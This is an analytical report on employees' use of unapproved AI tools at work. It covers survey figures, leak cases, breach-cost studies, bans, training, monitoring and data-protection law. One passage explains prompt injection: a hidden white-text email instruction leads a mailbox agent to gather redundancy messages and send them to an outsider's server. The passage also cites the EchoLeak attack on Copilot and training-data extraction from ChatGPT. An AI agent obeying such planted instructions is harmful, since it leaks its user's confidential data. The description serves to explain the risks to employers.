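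The three sources differ more on the share of all employees. Verizon's figures imply about 30%, and Reco's 2025 report gives 27% for smaller companies. Both are within the surveys' range of 17% to 36% after a rough correction for including too many AI users. Netskope's figures imply only 7% (47% of its 15%). All three are well below the highest survey results, such as UpGuard's 81%, although use on personal phones could explain part of the difference.

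The records can't confirm or refute KnowBe4's 55% figure for Britain. Zscaler counted 25 billion AI transactions there between June and December 2025, but that total can't show how many employees used AI, let alone how many used unapproved tools.

Approval is also hard to find in a log. A security team can label a tool unauthorised because it isn't on a list, or an account personal because of its email address. But most users of unapproved tools in Cybernews's survey had their manager's support, and spoken permission leaves no network record.

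## Leaks and losses linked to AI tools

A network log can record that an employee sent a confidential document to ChatGPT, but not what happened to it next. What happens depends largely on the kind of account the employee used. If a human resources manager pastes a plan to close a factory into her personal ChatGPT account and asks for a clearer version, she has disclosed the plan to OpenAI. That disclosure alone may break a confidentiality agreement. The plan could then reach other people in several ways, some much more likely than others.

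### What can happen to a pasted document

OpenAI stores the chat on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere. If the manager deletes the chat, OpenAI normally removes it from those systems within 30 days. OpenAI may keep it longer for security or legal reasons, or if OpenAI has already removed identifying details and unlinked the chat from her account. If she never deletes it, she can still open the plan after leaving to work for a competitor.

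OpenAI also lets a limited number of its staff and contractors see chats to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, handle a legal matter or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. They presumably never read most chats, but OpenAI still asks people not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used".

DNV's *The Shadow AI Catch-22*, an article by a Norwegian risk-management company, puts data leakage and training first among the risks of shadow AI. Training adjusts a language model's internal numbers so that it predicts text better, and the model can memorise passages in the process, especially ones that appear many times. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues got ChatGPT to reproduce some of its training data, mostly text from the public web, by telling it to repeat a single word forever. A factory closure plan that one person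 pasted once is much less likely to resurface, and a stranger would probably have to know what to ask for. OpenAI also tries to reduce the personal information in its training data, but that may not help here, because a factory closure isn't personal information.

A stolen password is a more ordinary danger. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found ChatGPT logins from more than 100,000 infected devices in data that criminals were trading. Anyone who gets into the manager's account can read her whole chat history. An enterprise account is safer in this respect if the employer's login system requires a second proof of identity and blocks access for people who leave.

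ChatGPT users can also share a conversation through a link, and anyone with the link can read it. In the summer of 2025, thousands of shared chats appeared in Google searches because their owners had ticked a box that made them discoverable, in many cases probably without understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the checkbox, but users can still share links and manage them in its data controls.

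A court can also demand the chat. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumer chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted themselves. The obligation lasted until late September and didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise. The manager's employer could also need the chat, for instance if workers sue over the closure, but a company can't preserve a chat in an account it doesn't know about. Prompts can count as business records or as evidence that a company has to hand over, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control*, an article for legal and security professionals.

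Terms differ between providers and change over time. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would start training on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts unless users opted out. It extended storage to five years for users who allowed training and kept the existing 30-day limit for those who didn't. The change did not apply to business products such as Claude for Work, and OpenAI also excludes business accounts from training by default. An enterprise account therefore keeps employees' chats out of training by default and gives the employer more control, but the provider still receives what employees enter, and a court can still demand it.

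### When the tool is an agent

An agent connected to the manager's mailbox chooses what to read within the permissions she gave it. If she asks it to summarise last month's correspondence, it could send the AI provider the closure plan along with 200 emails she had forgotten about.

The connection usually works through a token, a long code that acts as a key to the mailbox. The agent's provider stores the token so that she doesn't have to log in each time, but a thief who copies it may be able to read her email too. In August 2025 criminals stole tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce databases. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. These companies had connected Drift as an ordinary business product, so the theft wasn't a case of shadow AI.

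An outsider may also be able to steer the agent without stealing anything. A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of emails as text, and it can't reliably distinguish the user's instructions from those in an email. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider might send the manager an email containing, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI assistant to find messages about redundancies and add their contents to a web address. Days later, she asks the agent a question about her inbox. The agent reads the hidden instruction, collects the messages and opens the address, which sends their contents to the outsider's server.

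In June 2025, researchers at Aim Labs disclosed an attack of this type on Microsoft's Copilot and named it EchoLeak. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Many agents also keep a searchable memory of past interactions and can read a computer's files and clipboard, according to Cyberhaven, which sells data security software. One careless permission may therefore expose documents created after the employee granted it.

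Many companies couldn't say what an AI agent can reach. In a survey for the technology company Thales, only 34% of organisations knew where all their data was (Lichtenberg, 2026). According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, agents often have high privileges and are hard to track. The law firm Baker Donelson reports in *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* that only 46% of the organisations IBM studied in 2026 secure the machine accounts and access keys in their AI systems. In BlackFog's January 2026 survey, 51% of employees had linked AI tools to other work systems without the IT department's approval.

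### What employees say they share

The largest figure on data sharing comes from PagerDuty, which found that 88% of office professionals had shared work-related information with public AI tools. That figure would include people who shared only harmless information, such as an email about the office party, so the breakdown is more informative.

| Shared with public AI tools | Office professionals |
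|---|---|
| Emails and other correspondence | 43% |
| Meeting notes or summaries | 40% |
| Customer data or information | 34% |
| Financial information | 31% |
| Confidential company documents or strategies | 31% |
| Code or technical specifications | 23% |

Emails and meeting notes can be confidential or trivial. The other four categories are more likely to be sensitive, though financial information can include published annual reports. People could choose several answers, so adding the four percentages would count some of them more than once. The share who disclosed something from at least one of the four categories is between 34%, the figure for customer data, and 88%. The table's clearest figure for sensitive disclosures is the 31% who shared confidential documents or strategies.

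PagerDuty defines public tools as ones outside the company's internal systems, and employers may allow some of them. At most 66% of respondents had used a tool they believed was forbidden, so at least 22% had shared work information with a public tool but had never used one they believed was forbidden.

In Cybernews's survey, 75% of people who used unapproved tools said they "may have shared potentially sensitive information", according to MarketingProfs. This wording leaves it unclear whether they shared information and whether it was sensitive. In TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work*, the same people "admit to sharing sensitive data", without either qualification. Employee data was the most common type (35%), followed by customer data (32%) and internal documents (27%).

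Since 59% of Cybernews's respondents used unapproved tools, the share of all employees who may have disclosed something sensitive through one is

0.75 × 59% = 44%

This figure is almost certainly too high for the American workforce, since it nearly equals the 45% of employees who, according to Gallup, used AI at work at all. KnowBe4 reports that only one in ten British employees knowingly share sensitive information with unapproved tools, and the word "knowingly" may account for much of the difference.

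*Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) reports a 93% increase in employees attempting to upload sensitive data. Despite the title, not all of these attempts were necessarily completed, because security software may have stopped many of them. Zscaler's count of AI transactions also rose by 83% in a year. If the two figures are comparable, the increase in attempts mostly reflects greater use of AI rather than greater carelessness.

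### Samsung, New South Wales and CISA

The best-known leak happened at Samsung in the spring of 2023. According to Korean press reports, the company's semiconductor division began allowing ChatGPT on 11 March and recorded three incidents within about three weeks. One employee pasted in the source code of a faulty program and asked for a fix. Another asked ChatGPT to improve code for identifying defective equipment. A third transcribed a meeting recording and had ChatGPT write the minutes.

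Samsung first limited the length of prompts, and in May it banned generative AI tools on company devices. DNV uses the case to illustrate the risks of shadow AI, but the division had allowed the tool when the leaks happened. It had not allowed staff to put confidential material into it. There is no public evidence that the code reached a competitor or that ChatGPT repeated it to another user. The known damage is that OpenAI received the code and Samsung's staff lost the use of the tool.

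A case in Australia fits the term "shadow AI" better. In March 2025 a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority, which helps people recover from natural disasters, uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT, a tool the authority hadn't authorised. The spreadsheet had more than 12,000 rows of information about people who had applied to a housing programme after floods, including contact details and some health information. Those people didn't hear about the breach until the authority announced it in October, more than six months later. The authority said that up to 3,000 people might be affected and that it had found no evidence of the data becoming public.

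The third case involves Madhu Gottumukkala, the acting head of CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency. Politico reported in January 2026 that he had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. The documents weren't classified, but they were labeled "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated security warnings. His department blocked ChatGPT for most employees at the time, but he had asked for and received an exception. The tool was therefore approved for him, at least on paper, but that didn't make the documents suitable for it. Officials reviewed whether the uploads had done any harm, but Politico couldn't establish what they concluded.

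Public cases like these are a poor guide to how often leaks happen. The Australian authority had to deal with thousands of affected residents, and the other two cases came out through the press. A private company that finds its strategy document in an employee's chat history has little reason to announce it. Harm is also hard to trace, because a competitor who benefits from a leaked plan won't say where it came from.

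### What IBM's breach studies measure

Much of the writing about the cost of shadow AI relies on one number, $670,000, from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people at 600 organisations for the report. IBM, which sells security products, sponsored the study and analysed the results. All 600 organisations had a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025, so the study can't show how likely a company is to have one.

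In answer to a question about whether they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 20% of the organisations said yes and 11% were unsure. IBM writes that the 20% "suffered a breach due to security incidents involving shadow AI", but the published question doesn't ask what caused the breach. Only 44% of organisations with such an incident reported that it had compromised data. Multiplying the two gives

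0.20 × 44% = 9%

of breached organisations with a shadow AI incident that compromised data, less than half of the published 20%.

IBM's summary conflates two cost comparisons in the report. Breaches involving shadow AI cost $4.63 million on average, about $200,000 more than the $4.44 million average for all breaches. The $670,000 is the difference in breach costs between organisations with a high level of shadow AI ($4.74 million) and those with little or none ($4.07 million), whether or not shadow AI played any part in the breach.

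The averages also give a rough idea of how many organisations IBM put in each group. If h is the share with a high level of shadow AI, then

4.74h + 4.07(1 − h) = 4.44

which gives h = 0.55. More than half of the organisations seem to have had a high level of shadow AI, and since only 20% reported an incident, most of that group can't have done so. A company where shadow AI is common may also have weak security in general, which would make its breaches more expensive for other reasons. The $670,000 is therefore a poor estimate of what an unapproved chatbot costs a company.

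The 2026 study covered 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery reports that the share with shadow AI incidents rose to 43%, and that breaches involving shadow AI cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. Of the shadow AI incidents, 49% caused data loss or compromise, so about 21% of the breached organisations had such an incident, up from 9%. In about one in five shadow AI incidents, the organisation paid a regulatory fine.

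The jump from 20% to 43% probably reflects a real increase. Companies may have become better at noticing shadow AI, but the share that regularly audit for it fell from 34% to 29%. The sample is a bigger problem because Ponemon recruits different organisations each year and doesn't choose them at random. IBM warns that margins of error therefore don't apply, and nobody can calculate how much of the jump comes from surveying different companies.

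### Leaks through approved tools

BlackFog's survey of November 2026 is the main evidence that approval doesn't prevent leaks. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that the survey covered 400 security decision-makers at companies with more than 500 employees, half of them in Britain and half in the United States. Of these, 47% had experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools, and 77% of that group (about 145 of the 400) said a company-approved tool was involved.

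Approval usually settles which company receives the data and on what terms. It doesn't stop an employee from uploading a file she shouldn't share with anyone, and it may lead people to upload more because they assume an approved tool is safe for everything. Nearly all the companies (98%) had a policy on AI use, but 35% had no technical means of enforcing their written rules about what not to put in a prompt. Only 48% could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, and 56% said that agents acting for employees fell outside their existing controls. Some of that 56% must also have claimed comprehensive technical controls for their AI policies, since 56% of companies made that claim and the two shares add up to more than 100%.

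The 77% figure also leaves the line between approved and unapproved tools unclear. If an employee leaked a customer list through a free account with an approved chatbot, her security manager could reasonably have attributed the leak to either an approved tool or an unapproved one.

The 77% is a share of organisations, not of incidents as Coker (2026) describes it in *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools*. A company with one leak through Copilot and 50 through personal accounts would count towards it. Some respondents in the other 23% may not have known which tool was involved, so their leaks didn't necessarily come through unapproved tools.

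Even a true share of incidents couldn't show which kind of tool is riskier, because the risk per user depends on how many people use each kind. Suppose 1,000 employees each use one kind of tool and cause 77 leaks through approved tools and 23 through unapproved ones. Comparing the risk per user would still require knowing how many of the 1,000 used each kind.

| Users of approved tools | Users of unapproved tools | Leaks per 100 approved users | Leaks per 100 unapproved users |
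|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| 770 | 230 | 10 | 10 |
| 900 | 100 | 8.6 | 23 |

If employees are split evenly between approved and unapproved tools, the approved ones are more than three times as risky. If 90% use approved tools, the unapproved ones are nearly three times as risky, with the same 100 leaks. The risks are equal at 77%, and the real share could be higher or lower. In KnowBe4's survey, 86% of AI users relied entirely or mostly on tools from their employer. Netskope found a more even division, with 62% of AI users on managed accounts and 47% on personal ones.

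IBM's and BlackFog's studies covered different kinds of incident, which may be why their results seem to contradict each other. In IBM's studies, more organisations reported incidents with shadow AI than with their own AI models and applications (20% against 13% in 2025, and 43% against 21% in 2026). The figures for organisations' own AI cover security incidents such as a compromised plug-in, whereas BlackFog asked about exposure of sensitive data, which could include an employee pasting the wrong file into Copilot.

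Security managers are also more likely to learn about a leak if it happens through a tool they administer, because an enterprise account gives them records. Half of the office professionals PagerDuty surveyed had used AI for work on a personal device. When data leaks from a home laptop through a personal account, the employer has no record of it, so BlackFog's 77% figure probably overstates the role of approved tools.

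## Why staff use unapproved tools, and what employers have tried

How an employer can respond to unapproved tools depends on why staff use them. If staff have no chatbot at work, the company can buy one. Buying one won't help much if staff already have one and would rather the company didn't see what they type.

### The reasons people give

In Microsoft's survey of British employees, 41% said they use consumer AI tools because they are used to them in their personal lives. Only 28% said their company provides no approved option.

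Even employees who have approved AI tools are not always happy with them. According to Pressat, 52% of employers in the Cybernews survey had approved or provided AI tools, but only 33% of the employees who use those tools say they fully meet their needs. The release's title, "2/3 of approved tools fail employees", misstates this result. The survey counted people, not tools, and a tool that doesn't fully meet someone's needs may still be useful. Approved tools probably do fall short for many employees, though, since IBM reports that nearly 40% of American office workers prefer outside AI tools for their better features.

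TrustedTech asked British users of unapproved tools why they used them. Lagonsin reports that 24% mentioned limited access to approved products, 21% said the unapproved ones were more efficient, and 21% didn't want their employer to store or see their data. These answers cover at most 66% of users, so at least a third had other reasons, which may include familiarity.

People can only choose from the reasons a questionnaire offers, and Microsoft and TrustedTech both make money when an employer buys Copilot. A trade union's questionnaire would probably have included having too much work as a reason.

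The 21% who want privacy from their employer are the hardest to win over. Some of them may fear for their reputation. In TrustedTech's survey, 20% of British respondents thought using AI could harm their career, and 19% worried it could raise doubts about their ability. The Australian Government's *Manage unapproved AI use* also says some people keep their AI use secret because they consider it cheating or don't want to look lazy. The experiments on the social penalty for using AI suggest that this fear has some basis. Someone with this fear may prefer having no account to having an enterprise account that keeps records for administrators.

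### Managers and senior leaders

Most users of unapproved tools in the Cybernews survey (57%) said their direct manager knew and approved. *Shadow AI is the silent data risk taking over workplaces* reports that another 16% said their manager didn't care. That leaves 27% of users, or about 16% of all employees, whose manager might have objected or didn't know. These are employees' guesses, and a manager who has never mentioned ChatGPT could seem supportive to one person and indifferent to another.

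A manager's attitude matters because she also sets the deadlines. If a report is due at three o'clock, her team will often use ChatGPT even if company policy forbids it.

Managers are also heavy users of unapproved tools. In Britain, 62% of senior leaders in TrustedTech's survey used them, twice the 31% of employees below decision-maker level. TechRadar reports the same pattern from the Cybernews survey in the United States, with 93% of executives and senior managers, 73% of managers and 62% of professionals using them. Senior people may do more of the writing and summarising that chatbots are good at, and fewer colleagues can tell them to stop. It is also less clear what "unapproved" means for them, since it isn't obvious whose approval a chief executive needs to open a Claude account.

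In TrustedTech's survey, 62% of British senior leaders and 31% of other British employees use unapproved tools. At those rates, a company with 100 senior leaders and 900 other employees would have 62 leaders and 279 others using them, so leaders would be only 18% of the users. The survey therefore doesn't show that shadow AI "is being driven from the top down", as TrustedTech's founder, Julian Hamood, concludes. Leaders may still account for more of the danger, because they have wider access to sensitive systems and strategic data, as Compare the Cloud's *Senior leaders are the biggest shadow AI users* points out.

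A security department that wants to restrict these tools may therefore get little help from senior leaders. Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026) describes a BlackFog survey in which 69% of presidents and other top executives were comfortable with staff using unsanctioned AI. In ManageEngine's survey, only 31% of IT decision-makers believed that senior leaders in other departments fully understood the risks.

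The same Human Resources Director article reports that 69% of top executives put speed before security when they use AI, compared with 37% of frontline staff. The figures come from Teramind, which sells software for monitoring employees. Teramind surveyed 300 security leaders, so it is unclear who answered for the frontline staff.

### Bans and blocking

A written ban relies on staff obeying it, while blocking makes the tool unreachable from the company's devices or network. Many security vendors and some AI vendors argue that neither works.

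In UpGuard's survey, 45% of workers find ways around blocks, which UpGuard summarizes as "Blocking fails". The other 55% don't, and the survey may count someone who got around a block once last year the same as someone who does it every day. Teramind also reports that 45% of employees find workarounds when their employer restricts AI tools, but this isn't reliable confirmation, since Teramind surveyed security leaders and may have taken the number from somewhere else.

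In PagerDuty's survey, 53% said someone had told them to stop using an AI tool. So employers do object, but this figure doesn't show whether those people stopped.

TrustedTech's survey of British employees suggests that a ban would have a large effect. It found that 47% currently use unapproved AI tools, while 22% said they would keep using AI tools even if their organisation banned them and they risked disciplinary action. If everyone in the 22% is also in the 47%, more than half of current users didn't say they would defy a ban. But people are poor at predicting their own behaviour, and the punishment in the question was hypothetical.

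Better evidence comes from Denmark. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) uses a survey of 25,000 workers conducted in late 2024 with Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office. It covered 11 occupations in which chatbots are useful, including accountants, teachers, lawyers and software developers. Unlike most surveys on shadow AI, this survey had no sponsor with a product to sell.

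The two economists compared workers of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation. Where the employer banned chatbots, the share who had used them for work was about a third of the baseline rate. If the baseline is the 47% they report for workplaces that don't encourage chatbots, about 16% of workers under a ban had used one. Only 6% of the workers were under a ban at all, so people who had used a chatbot at a workplace that prohibits it made up about 1% of the total:

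0.06 × 16% = 1%

Some of these people may have used it before the ban began. So defying a ban seems to have been rare in these occupations, and most unapproved use must have happened where the rules were loose or missing.

Bans also seem to stop women more than men. In workplaces that don't encourage chatbots, women were about 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have used one. Under a ban, about 80% of that gap remained, or nearly 10 points. Only about 16% of people use chatbots, so with equal numbers of men and women, a gap that size would mean roughly 21% of men and 11% of women use them. Humlum and Vestergaard mention a similar result among Norwegian students, where the gap came largely from men who said they would keep using the tools despite a ban.

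Bans could look more effective than they are because employers didn't impose them at random. A workplace may be more likely to ban chatbots if its staff have little use for them. The comparison within occupations removes only some of this problem.

The other is concealment. The case for bans depends heavily on workers answering honestly, and those under a ban have more reason than others to deny using a chatbot, even to a statistics office. In Nguyen and Goto's list experiment, Vietnamese students had cheated with ChatGPT at about 2.5 times the rate they admitted. If Danish workers under a ban hid their use to the same degree, the true figure would be about 39% instead of 16%, and the ban would have achieved little. That estimate is probably too high, because the students risked expulsion and the workers' answers didn't go to their employers.

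According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), many Danish workers who didn't use ChatGPT named employer restrictions as a barrier to using it.

The main objection to bans is that they drive the remaining use out of sight. DNV, which sells cybersecurity services, predicts that the companies with the fewest incidents will be those that offer easy, approved ways to use AI, rather than those with the strictest bans. A defender of bans could reply that a small amount of hidden use may do less harm than a large amount of visible use. If a ban cuts the number of people pasting documents into consumer accounts from 470 to 160, the company would need to lose a great deal of oversight to end up worse off. But if those 160 are the company's heaviest users and they move to their own phones, most of the risk may remain.

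Banning AI tools also means losing the time they save. Danish users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Microsoft's British respondents reported saving 7.75 hours a week. The Danish figure is from late 2024, when models were much weaker, so a ban probably loses more time now. A company that bans chatbots because it handles medical records might reasonably accept losing an hour per user each week, but would find it much harder to accept losing a whole working day.

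### Supplying approved tools

The most popular advice is to give staff a good approved tool, on the theory that they won't bother with a consumer account if the company's is just as easy to use. Heaton, a British technology consultant, argues in *Your policy is why they went around you* (2026) that staff will use the unapproved tool if the approved one is slower, worse or "three approvals away". The approval process may matter as much as the tool's quality. In ManageEngine's survey, 48% of IT decision-makers said employees bypass the formal approval process when they adopt new tools.

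Microsoft found that familiarity is the main reason people use consumer tools. If that is right, an employer should probably buy an enterprise version of whatever its staff already use at home, which for many people is ChatGPT, though Microsoft draws a different conclusion.

The best before-and-after evidence comes from Netskope's network records, in which the share of AI users with personal accounts fell sharply as company-managed accounts spread. This fits the idea that approved tools replace unapproved ones. But the number of people with personal accounts grew, because many more people used AI. Some new users may have discovered AI through their company's tool and then opened a personal account too. The records also can't separate the effect of supplying approved tools from the effect of blocking unapproved ones, because most Netskope customers do some of both.

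Humlum and Vestergaard returned to the Danish survey in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), which separates the effects of encouraging chatbot use, providing an enterprise chatbot and offering training.

| What the employer does | Workers who have used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% |
| Provides an enterprise chatbot | 57% |
| Offers training | 69% |
| Encourages use | 76% |
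| All three | 93% |

The share of workers who use chatbots daily rises from 7% with none of the three to 28% with all of them.

This table counts the use of any chatbot, approved or not, so it doesn't show that approved tools work. The 57% could all be using the company's chatbot, or they could include many who prefer their own. Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive. It is still useful to employers because it shows that doing nothing doesn't keep AI out of a workplace. Where the employer had done nothing to promote a chatbot, 41% had used one.

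The table also contains a warning for employers who encourage AI without paying for it. Only 61% of the firms that encourage chatbots have an enterprise one. About 43% of workers are at workplaces that encourage chatbots, so if the 61% applies to workers as well as firms, the share whose employer encourages chatbots but doesn't supply an enterprise version is

0.43 × 39% = 17%

Many of these people presumably do as their employer suggests and open a consumer account. The employer has approved AI use without providing a safe tool for it.

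A randomised experiment could settle much of this. Humlum and Vestergaard cite one by Dillon and colleagues (2025), who gave randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft's Copilot and found that take-up depended heavily on their employer. In a similar trial, researchers could count visits to consumer chatbots by workers with and without Copilot. If visits fell only among those with Copilot, the approved tool would be the likely cause.

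Approved tools leak too, as critics of this approach argue and BlackFog's survey of security managers found. But an enterprise account at least gives the employer a contract with the provider and a record of what happened, which is useful even if the number of mistakes stays the same.

### Written policy and training

Many employees don't know whether their company has a policy on AI, so writing one and telling people about it seems an obvious step. The policy can name the approved tools and accounts, and training can explain what not to enter. Heaton suggests keeping four things out of every AI tool: customers' personal data, anything under a confidentiality agreement, login details and unpublished financial figures. People are more likely to remember four categories than a general instruction to use good judgement. But the list would also forbid a customer service team from using an approved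 tool on customer emails, which may be why the company bought it. Such a company would need separate rules for its enterprise accounts.

The *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), from Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, lists usage policies among the immediate priorities for public bodies and recommends that the policies cover tools staff already use informally.

It is unclear whether training reduces unapproved use. UpGuard says that it doesn't, and that it may even make people overconfident. The evidence on its web page is that 40% of employees recall AI training and 40% use unapproved tools daily. These figures don't show whether trained employees are more or less likely to use unapproved tools. In a company of 1,000 people, with 400 trained and 400 daily users, the two groups could be the same people or have nobody in common. The totals would also be the same if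 training made no difference, with 40% of both trained and untrained employees (160 and 240 people) using unapproved tools daily.

UpGuard may have made the right comparison in its full report, but a higher rate among trained employees still wouldn't show that training backfires. Companies may send their most enthusiastic AI users to training first, and those people are also more likely to remember it.

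In the Danish data, training is associated with more chatbot use. Workers report smaller benefits from chatbots when their employer offers training without also encouraging use. Humlum and Vestergaard think this is because some training aims to prevent misuse rather than raise productivity. The survey didn't cover unapproved tools, so it can't show whether that training succeeds.

In the closest experiment, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested training about phishing, the use of fake emails to trick people, on more than 19,000 employees of a Californian hospital system. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained employees. Training on AI might work better, since telling employees which chatbot to use is simpler than teaching them to spot a fake email. But employers would be unwise to rely on training alone.

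Employers who rely on training also assume that staff don't understand the risk, and survey results on this are mixed. ManageEngine found that 50% of employees see little or no risk in unapproved tools, while 76% of TrustedTech's British respondents acknowledged that the tools pose security or privacy risks. The wording may explain much of the difference, because people can agree that a risk exists and still consider it small. In Microsoft's survey, only 32% were concerned about the privacy of company or customer data in consumer AI tools. If most people already know of the risk and don't worry about it, a course that repeats the warning will achieve little, and one that shows them how to do the same task in an approved tool might achieve more.

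### Monitoring

Employers can use network and device records to see which tools people use, and some software warns employees before they upload something sensitive. Employers hope to find risky habits early, and they hope staff will be more careful if they know they are being monitored.

Most of the evidence for this comes from companies that sell monitoring. Teramind reports that the organisations with the most mature AI governance had greater visibility into AI use rather than stricter rules. This is close to circular, because Teramind decided which organisations to call mature and sells software that provides visibility. The finding also doesn't show that monitoring reduces unapproved use, because better visibility reveals more of it.

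Monitoring could increase the use of unapproved tools. In TrustedTech's survey, 28% of British employees worried that their employer monitors their use of AI tools. Some people use unapproved tools because they want privacy, and keeping records of what they do with the company chatbot gives them another reason to avoid it. This is consistent with Almog's experiment with freelancers, in which people used AI advice less when an evaluator could see it.

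Research on other kinds of monitoring is also discouraging. Thiel and colleagues (2023) found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

The privacy objection is stronger for chatbots than for most office software, because people tell chatbots things they wouldn't put in an email. An employee might ask one how to word a complaint about her boss, whether her symptoms entitle her to sick leave, or how to join a union. An employer that stores every prompt will collect all of this, and someone may then use it for purposes unrelated to security, such as deciding whom to promote. In a 2023 poll commissioned by Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, 70% of the public said they would find workplace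 monitoring intrusive.

The law also limits how employers can monitor staff. Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer, was dismissed after his employer read his messages on a work chat account, including ones to his brother and his fiancée. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his right to a private life. It said that courts should consider whether the employer had given notice of the monitoring, how far it went, what justified it and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In its guidance, the British regulator similarly expects employers to tell workers about monitoring, have a lawful reason for it and assess the effect on privacy before starting any that is likely to pose a high risk.

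An employer can answer many of these objections by collecting less data. To find out whether staff use consumer accounts, it needs the name of the service and the type of account, not the text of the prompts. Software can warn an employee about a credit card number without sending the employee's name to a manager. The employer could also start with totals for each department, which are enough to show, for example, that the marketing team needs a better tool. These measures wouldn't catch someone determined to steal data, but most people who use shadow AI aren't trying to steal anything.

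The cheapest alternative is to ask staff what they use and what it saves them, without punishing anyone for the answer. Heaton recommends this and points out that a small firm can do it in an afternoon. The answers will be incomplete, for the same reasons that surveys are, but they show why people chose a tool, which a network log can't.

### What the NCSC advises

Britain's NCSC gave much the same diagnosis as the surveys in its advice on shadow AI, published on 7 September 2026. It says that where security policies "cannot meet business needs", employees will probably keep adopting new AI services before their organisation can assess them or provide alternatives (quoted in ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*). It expects cheaper and more capable AI to reinforce the trend.

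The NCSC advises people to think carefully about which AI service they use before sharing data, but says it isn't recommending that they stop using AI. It tells organisations to try to reduce shadow AI rather than expect to eliminate it. ITPro's description of this as a call for a crackdown is therefore strange. David Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, told Infosecurity Magazine that organisations "can't hope to block connections to all possible AI tools" and need to discuss openly which tools staff want and set clear limits on their use. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* summarises the advice as setting realistic policies, trying to understand why people use unapproved tools, and providing secure alternatives where appropriate.

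Blocking some AI tools can reduce a company's risk even though, as Chismon points out, no list can include them all. If most unapproved use involves a few famous chatbots, blocking those would stop most of it, at least until people found replacements.

The NCSC's first recommendation is a positive security culture, in which people can raise a problem or ask for a tool without fear of blame. This is harder to implement than a web filter. The NCSC's *Growing positive security cultures* says its principles describe a healthy culture but are not a guide to creating one.

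The agency took the same approach to shadow IT in a July 2023 post, *Spotlight on shadow IT*, so its 2026 advice rests mainly on its experience with other software. The Microsoft figure it cites for shadow AI, 71%, is not evidence of which response works.

### What the law requires

An employer's main legal duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, and its British version. Both apply only to personal data, meaning information about identifiable people. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is responsible for it. An analyst who pastes a customer list into ChatGPT to do her job is normally acting for her employer, so the employer remains responsible even if it doesn't know about her account.

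An employer has to protect personal data with security measures that suit the risk. If it uses an outside company to process the data, it needs a contract that limits what that company may do. OpenAI offers such a contract for its business products but not for consumer accounts. An employer whose staff use consumer accounts would therefore need some other legal basis for handing over the data, and it would struggle to find one for a customer list.

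If a disclosure counts as a personal data breach, the employer must report it to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk is high, the employer must also tell the people affected. The most serious violations of the law carry fines of up to £17.5 million in Britain and €20 million in the EU, or 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

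The Dutch data protection authority applied these rules to chatbots in August 2024, after several organisations reported breaches. In one case, an employee of a doctors' practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules, which the authority regarded as a data breach. It added that when an organisation's policy permits such use, there may be no breach, but the use is often still illegal.

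Data protection law doesn't cover documents such as a secret formula or a plan to close a factory unless they also contain information about people. They may qualify as trade secrets, but EU and British law protect a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that knows its engineers paste formulas into consumer chatbots and does nothing about it could find it hard to prove that it took such steps.

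Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect on 2 February 2025, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have a sufficient level of AI literacy. The level required depends on what staff already know and what they use the systems for. The European Commission has said that the duty applies even to a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertisements or translate text, and that the company should tell them about risks such as invented facts. In November 2025 the Commission proposed removing the duty from companies and instead requiring itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy, so the 2025 text may be out of date and employers would need to check the current wording before relying on it. The UK GDPR has no equivalent duty, although staff training can be part of the security measures it requires.

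It is less clear how Article 4 applies to shadow AI. The Act covers organisations that use an AI system "under their authority", so an employer could argue that a chatbot it has banned isn't under its authority. The argument is weaker if managers know staff are using the chatbot and say nothing.

Labour law can also affect which tools an employer supplies. In Germany, works councils, which represent a company's employees, have a say over technology that can monitor staff. In January 2024 a works council asked the Hamburg Labour Court to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court refused, partly because the employer couldn't monitor what staff did in those accounts. If the company had supplied enterprise accounts with records for administrators, as most security advice recommends, the works council would have had a stronger case.
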